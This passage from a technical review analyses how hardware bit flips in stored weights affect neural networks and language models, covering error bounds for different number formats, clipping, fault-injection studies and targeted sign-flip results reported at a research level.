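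Zhang and colleagues tested networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units, storing 4 to 8 bits per parameter, against attacks that flipped 1 to 4 bits. The networks were trained on MNIST or on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For comparison, they built a separate network for every possible attack and checked each one over the input region. An MNIST network with 100 hidden units has about 80,000 parameters, so at 8 bits each it has about 640,000 possible single flips. The interval method was up to 30 times faster than checking each network separately and proved a similar number of cases. The exact search settled many of the cases the interval method left open. The tool proved most of the benchmark's unattacked networks safe from the attacks considered.

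These proofs cover a much smaller set of faults than the 2017 formula. By default, they assume that an attacker can change only one parameter, because the usual way to flip bits from outside, repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, rarely changes more than one. A crashed unit with 100 outgoing connections has the same effect as setting 100 weights to 0 at once, and the satellite chip may lose 50 such units.

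The proofs also depend on the choice of input region. For a digit classifier, a natural region is a small neighbourhood around a real image, so the assessor needs that image. The inputs to a system like ACAS Xu are physical quantities such as distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer could define the region by giving a range for each quantity. Verifying the network's decisions over that region would then require no training data.

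## Do the bounds carry over to real hardware faults and large models?

The output error can be limited only if the size of the fault is limited. A flipped bit can change an integer weight by only a limited amount, but it can change a floating-point weight so much that the limit is useless unless the weight is clipped. The bounds are also harder to apply to transformers, the networks behind large language models, because the slope of their attention layers has no limit that holds for every input.

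### From a flipped bit to a weight error

The 8-bit format introduced earlier stores each weight as an integer times a step size s, usually the layer's largest absolute weight divided by 127. Flipping bit j changes the integer by 2^j, so the error doubles with each bit position. If the largest weight is 0.5, s is about 0.0039, and a stored 20 represents a weight of 0.079. Single flips change it as follows:

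| Flipped bit | New integer | Error in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | 21 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 84 | 0.25 |
| 7 (sign) | −108 | 0.50 |

A single flip changes a weight by at most 128s, so the earlier bounds apply. If the weight connects unit i to unit j, the flip changes j's input sum by at most 128s × C_i. The output error is at most this amount multiplied by K for each activation function on the way to the output and by j's path total p_j. With C_i = 1, K = 1 and p_j = 2, the sign flip in the table changes the output by at most about 1.

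A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 bits for the digits. Its value is ±m × 2^(e−127), where e is the number stored in the exponent bits and m is at least 1 and below 2. Flipping exponent bit j, counting from 0 at the lowest, multiplies or divides the weight by 2^(2^j). A weight of 0.5 has e = 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1, but flipping the highest gives 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The highest exponent bit is 0 in any weight between −2 and 2, so nearly every weight in an ordinary network has one bit that would make it enormous if flipped. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, also has 8 exponent bits and so has the same problem. In a ReLU network, a fault of this size is close to the unlimited Byzantine value that no network can tolerate.

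Clipping restores a useful limit on the error by forcing every loaded weight back into its layer's original range, here −0.5 to 0.5. A bit flip that turns 0.01 into 3.4 × 10³⁶ then leaves a weight of 0.5, an error of 0.49. In general, the error can't exceed twice the layer's largest absolute weight. The software must also replace values that are not valid numbers (NaNs), because a simple comparison may miss them.

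Another option is to clip each unit's output at the largest value it can reach in the intact network, which interval arithmetic can calculate from the weights and the declared input range. This never changes the intact network's output. In *SANAI*, a paper on error-correcting codes for weights, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) point out that existing activation-clipping methods need training data. Data allows tighter limits, since real inputs may never push a unit near its theoretical maximum.

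Integer networks are also vulnerable to floating-point faults, because the step size s is usually a floating-point number shared by a whole layer. A flip in its highest exponent bit rescales every weight in the layer. Such a flip is rare, since in a layer with 200,000 8-bit weights, a 32-bit step size and an 8-bit offset together make up only about 1 bit in 40,000. A certificate still has to cover these shared bits or assume that the hardware protects them.

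### What the number format predicts

Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate the expected squared error instead of the worst case. They assume that every stored bit flips independently with probability p, the bit error rate. For a unit that computes y = Σ w_i x_i from B-bit integer weights, the result is

expected (y′ − y)² = p(1 − p) × (4^B − 1)/3 × Σ x_i² + p² × (Σ x_i(1 + 2w_i))²

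The first term is the variance of the error. Its factor (4^B − 1)/3 is the sum of the squared changes that the individual bits can cause. For 8 bits, this sum is 21,845. The second term is the square of the average error. Like the first-order estimate, the variance adds squares, so it allows for errors that partly cancel.

For 100 inputs of 1 and p = 10⁻⁵, the root-mean-square error is about 4.7 integer steps, or 0.018 with the step size above. But 99.2% of such units have no flipped bits, and a single sign flip causes an error of 0.5. The expected square is therefore a poor guide to the error in a typical unit. It is even less informative for floating-point weights. At p = 10⁻⁸, a weight of 0.5 has a root-mean-square error of around 10³⁴, almost entirely because of one bit that flips in only one of every 100 million weights.

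The formula also contains the inputs x_i, although Bacellar and colleagues describe their analysis as independent of the dataset. An assessor without data can replace each x_i² in the first term with C², which gives an upper limit on the variance. The formula also assumes that errors in different weights are independent. If a broken memory line flips the same bit in many weights, their errors may all have the same sign, and the variance formula needs extra terms to account for the correlation.

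Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision makes a network more resilient, because the largest integer error grows in proportion to 2^B. But this error is measured in integer steps, and a format with fewer bits needs larger steps to cover the same range of weights. The table applies their formulas to a fixed range whose largest absolute weight is w_m, keeping only the main term. The last column divides the result by the mean squared weight. For integer layers, this assumes w_m is four times the root-mean-square weight. Binary weights can only be w_m or −w_m, so their root-mean-square weight is w_m.

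| Format | Error variance per weight | Relative to the mean squared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 1.35 × p × w_m² | 22p |
| 4-bit integer | 1.73 × p × w_m² | 28p |
| binary | 4 × p × w_m² | 4p |

Going from 8 bits to 4 slightly increases the error. Binary weights have the largest absolute error but the smallest error relative to the weights, because none of them is small compared with w_m. By this calculation, the absence of outliers is what reduces the relative error.

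### How well the predictions match fault injection

Bacellar and colleagues flipped random bits in small networks trained on tasks such as recognising digits and spoken keywords, running about 100 trials at each error rate. Their basic network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and 32-bit weights. Networks with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point weights fell to chance accuracy at an error rate of around 10⁻⁵, while binary networks stayed usable up to about 10⁻³.

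We can roughly predict the first of these thresholds by counting the expected flips. The basic MNIST network has about 203,000 weights, so at a bit-flip rate of 10⁻⁵, an average of two weights have a flip in their highest exponent bit. At 10⁻⁶, four in five networks have no flips in those bits.

The experiments, however, measured accuracy and never compared squared error with the formulas, so they support the predicted directions but not the predicted sizes. They didn't test the formula for plain integers, because networks with plain integer weights weren't accurate enough. The integer networks used a shared step size and offset instead.

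When Bacellar and colleagues widened the hidden layer of an MNIST network from 64 to 1,024 units, the wide network lost nearly 40% accuracy at an error rate of 10⁻⁵, while the narrow one largely kept its accuracy. They attribute this to the squared average error, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. That explanation is doubtful, because for 32-bit weights at this error rate, the term is at most about 1% of the variance, even with 1,024 inputs. The wide network also has 16 times as many weights. On average, eight of them have a flip in the highest exponent bit, compared with 0.5 in the narrow network, and this difference alone could explain the result.

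In the tests, sparse networks with at least 90% of their weights set to 0 tolerated higher error rates than dense networks of the same storage size. The formula supports the related claim that inputs equal to 0 contribute no error, but it doesn't directly cover zero weights, whose stored bits can also flip.

For depth, the analysis uses a recursion much like the one behind the worst-case bound, but with squared errors:

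e_l² = λ² × e_(l−1)² + ν

Here e_l² is the mean squared error after layer l, λ is the factor by which a layer multiplies earlier errors, and ν is the squared error added by flips in the layer itself. If λ is 0.72, as in the earlier random sigmoid network, the mean squared error never exceeds about 2.1ν at any depth. If λ is 1, it grows in proportion to depth, and if λ is above 1, it grows exponentially. Accuracy under faults did fall as the tested networks grew from one layer to six. But the recursion uses the same λ for every layer, and Bacellar and colleagues don't report its value for any trained network.

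The most resilient networks in their tests were lookup-table networks, which have no numerical weights. Each unit reads a few bits and uses them as an address in a small stored table, which returns 0 or 1. A unit with six inputs has a 64-bit table, and flipping one bit affects only one of the 64 input patterns. A larger table is no safer at a given error rate, because each lookup still returns a wrong bit with probability p. But a wrong output is off by only 1, and the final layer counts the votes of many tables.

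These networks lost about 2% accuracy with 10% of their bits flipped, and 8% with 20% flipped. Conventional convolutional networks with floating-point weights fell to chance accuracy with 1% flipped. At low error rates, these networks' advantage comes partly from their smaller size. The lookup network for MNIST takes 6 KiB and the basic 32-bit network takes 795 KiB, so an error rate of 10⁻⁵ flips an average of 0.5 bits in the lookup network and 65 in the 32-bit network.

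### Where damage concentrates

The same flip can do very different damage in different weights of a trained network. Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, estimate the damage from a sign flip as

damage = |gradient of the loss with respect to the weight| × 128s

In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 1% of the weights accounted for 19.5% of the total estimated damage, and the next 8% accounted for most of the rest. The most sensitive weight was at least 10,000 times as sensitive as the median one.

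If a layer has a single step size s, 128s is the same for all its weights, so the estimate differs between them only because of the gradient, not because of their own size. Computing the gradient requires labelled data, but the step size comes from the weights alone.

Rahaman and Bhunia then trained networks for ten more epochs with a penalty on both factors, discouraging weights that were unusually large for their layer and reducing the largest gradients. On nine combinations of vision model and dataset, the number of highly sensitive weights fell by a factor of 5 to 13, while accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points. Most of the improvement came from reducing the outlier weights, which gives some causal support for using a layer's largest weight as a measure of fragility, at least for 8-bit storage. Reducing the gradients alone lowered the estimate but not the damage from real flips, so a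 network's gradients can be misleading after training has targeted them.

Faults also do more damage in some layers than in others. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues flipped 2% of the bits in each layer and measured how much accuracy fell. A few early or narrow layers were fragile, while the large later layers, which hold most of the weights, were robust. In ResNet-18, the most damaging 1% of weights lay in layers containing 24.8% of the network. At an error rate of 6%, correcting errors in the top four bits of those layers kept accuracy at 95%, compared with 15% without correction.

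That test put errors only in the protected layers, so it doesn't show that the other layers don't need protection. In a harder test, Rahaman and colleagues also corrupted the layers where they had hidden the correction data. With 19% of the weights protected, accuracy was still 93.9% at an error rate of 6%. This is better evidence that most of the damage comes from a minority of layers.

### Do weight-only scores find the critical weights?

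Rahaman and colleagues compared a weight-only score with a gradient-based one on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and the weight-only score did badly. They used each score to choose which layers to protect, with a budget of about 40% of the weights. Ranking layers by total absolute weight selected 32 large ones. Multiplying each weight by its gradient before adding up, with gradients from only four prompts, selected 118 small ones. They then flipped ten sign bits known to be damaging, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 17.65 to 1,294. The gradient ranking had protected all ten of the affected weights, and the weight-only ranking none.

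The test favoured the gradient ranking because the attack also used gradients to choose its targets. Total absolute weight is also a crude score that mostly reflects layer size. A better data-free score for a connection from unit i to unit j would be 128s × C_i × p_j, the limit on the output error derived above for networks with K = 1. It accounts for both the input the weight receives and where its effect goes. The comparison didn't include such a score.

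The weights alone can still reveal some critical parameters. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv found damaging flips in many image classifiers without any data. This is consistent with the result for Qwen2-0.5B, because finding a few damaging weights is much easier than finding all of them. An attacker needs only one small set that works, so a designer who protects the highest-scoring weights fails if the score misses even one such set.

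### Pruning and adversarial training

*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* tested whether pruning makes a network more fragile, as it might by leaving fewer weights to share the computation. The test used a small MNIST network with three convolutional layers. All the pruned networks had also gone through adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. After pruning and retraining, randomly chosen remaining weights were set to 0. The table gives the mean accuracy over five runs, with the standard deviation for the middle column.

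| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights dead | 80% dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 11.8% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 12.2% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 12.8% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 11.4% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 12.5% |

Moderate pruning appears to improve fault tolerance, but the runs varied too much to be sure. The gap between no pruning and 40% pruning is only about 1.7 standard errors. Which weights failed mattered as much as how many failed. The fault percentages refer to the weights left after pruning, so 40% faults in the most heavily pruned network destroy only 8% of the original weights.

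The unpruned network was less tolerant of dead weights after adversarial training. Its accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than a normally trained network's, and the gap became clear above 20% faults. It had also trained for five extra epochs, so the altered images used in adversarial training may not be the only cause.

Adversarial training is meant to reduce a network's sensitivity to small input changes, which a whole-network Lipschitz constant bounds. If it also makes the network more sensitive to weight faults, a ranking by input sensitivity could wrongly place an adversarially trained network above a normally trained one for fault tolerance.

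### Why transformers are harder to bound

A transformer represents text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). In an attention layer, every token receives a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights of this average depend on dot products between token vectors, so the inputs are multiplied by one another as well as by the network's fixed weights. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs are unlimited.

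A one-dimensional example shows why. Let three tokens have the values x, a and −a, and let all the layer's weights be 1. The output for the first token is

f(x) = (x e^(x²) + a e^(ax) − a e^(−ax)) / (e^(x²) + e^(ax) + e^(−ax))

At x = 0 the slope is (1 + 2a²)/3, which is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. No single K bounds the slope for every a, even though the layer's weights stay the same. Kim and colleagues also proposed a version of attention based on distances between tokens, which does have a Lipschitz constant, but an assessor can't swap it into a model that someone else has already trained.

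Normalization partly solves the problem. Most transformers rescale each token's vector before attention. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's values and divides by their standard deviation, so a vector of d values has a length of about √d before it is multiplied by fixed learned weights. This bounds the inputs to attention, so its slope on them has a finite maximum. But normalization can itself magnify errors. It adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by 0, and if that constant is 10⁻⁵, the slope can reach about 316 for vectors whose values are nearly equal.

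An error can still do harm after its size is limited. If a bit flip turns one of 4,096 values into 10³⁰, layer normalization reduces that value to about 64 and sets all the others to about −0.016. The resulting vector has a normal length, but the information in the other 4,095 values is gone.

Residual connections add each block's input to its output, giving x + f(x). If f has Lipschitz constant L_f, the sum's constant is at most 1 + L_f. A transformer with 32 layers usually has 64 such additions. Multiplying their bounds gives a factor of about 450 if every L_f is 0.1, and about 2 × 10¹⁹ if every L_f is 1. Even when every L_f is below 1, an early error can reach the end through the residual connections alone, whereas in an ordinary chain of layers such factors would shrink it.

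The effect of some faults on their own layer is easy to bound. Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the output can't be longer than the longest vector being averaged. If V is the largest possible length of those vectors, a fault that affects only the attention weights changes the layer's output by at most 2V. Because the layer's inputs are normalized, its stored weights are enough to bound V. It is harder to follow the change through dozens of later blocks without the bound becoming enormous.

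### What faults do to language models

Rahaman and colleagues injected random bit errors into 8-bit language models with between 82 million and 13 billion parameters. At an error rate of 1%, the lowest nonzero rate they tested, every unprotected model failed. The perplexity of Llama-2-13B rose from 6.19 to about 380, and that of most of the smaller models rose to hundreds of thousands or more. But in a model with 13 billion 8-bit weights, a 1% error rate flips about a billion bits, so we can infer little from this result about a server whose memory has a handful of errors.

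The protected models give indirect evidence about small weight errors. Correcting a weight's top four bits leaves an error of at most 15 integer steps, or about 12% of the largest weight that shares its step size. With 40% of the weights protected and errors confined to them, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 6.20 at an error rate of 6%, almost the same as without errors. The perplexity of the smallest model, DistilGPT-2, rose from 67.9 to 84.0. Larger models may tolerate small errors better, but the models' step sizes were also set differently. Models below 7 billion parameters used one step size for a whole weight matrix, so a single outlier made every flip in the matrix larger, while the biggest models used a separate step size for each output channel.

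Flipping a few well-chosen bits can do as much damage as flipping millions at random. The table shows the effect of flipping the sign bits of weights that the attack rated most damaging. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Flips | MMLU before and after | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 3 | 45.6% → 45.2% | 17.65 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 10 | 45.6% → 25.8% | 17.65 → 1,294 |
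| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 79.2% → 23.5% | 7.74 → 7.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | 71.0% → 63.8% | 10.89 → 17.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10 | 71.0% → 27.0% | 10.89 → 64,978 |

A random bit flip in the 8-billion-parameter model has only about a 1 in 6 billion chance of hitting one of those ten bits, so the average effect of random faults is even further from the worst case than in small classifiers. The measure of damage also matters. Three flips in Qwen2.5-7B barely changed its perplexity but reduced its test score to the level of guessing.

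Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that setting a single parameter to 0 can destroy a model's ability to generate text, raising perplexity about a thousandfold. This fault is small compared with others in this section, since the error is no larger than the weight itself, and neither clipping nor integer storage would prevent it. The average-weight estimate could hardly detect such a parameter, because one weight among millions has almost no effect on a layer's mean. A method that follows individual connections might detect it, but only if its score reflects how the model uses that weight.

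These language-model studies don't compare the measured damage with a bound computed from the weights alone. The path-metric bounds tested on ResNet-18 don't cover attention, and Bacellar and colleagues tested their formulas only on networks of up to about 14 MiB. None of this work tests whether any data-free bound is low enough to be useful for a large language model, or can even rank two such models correctly.
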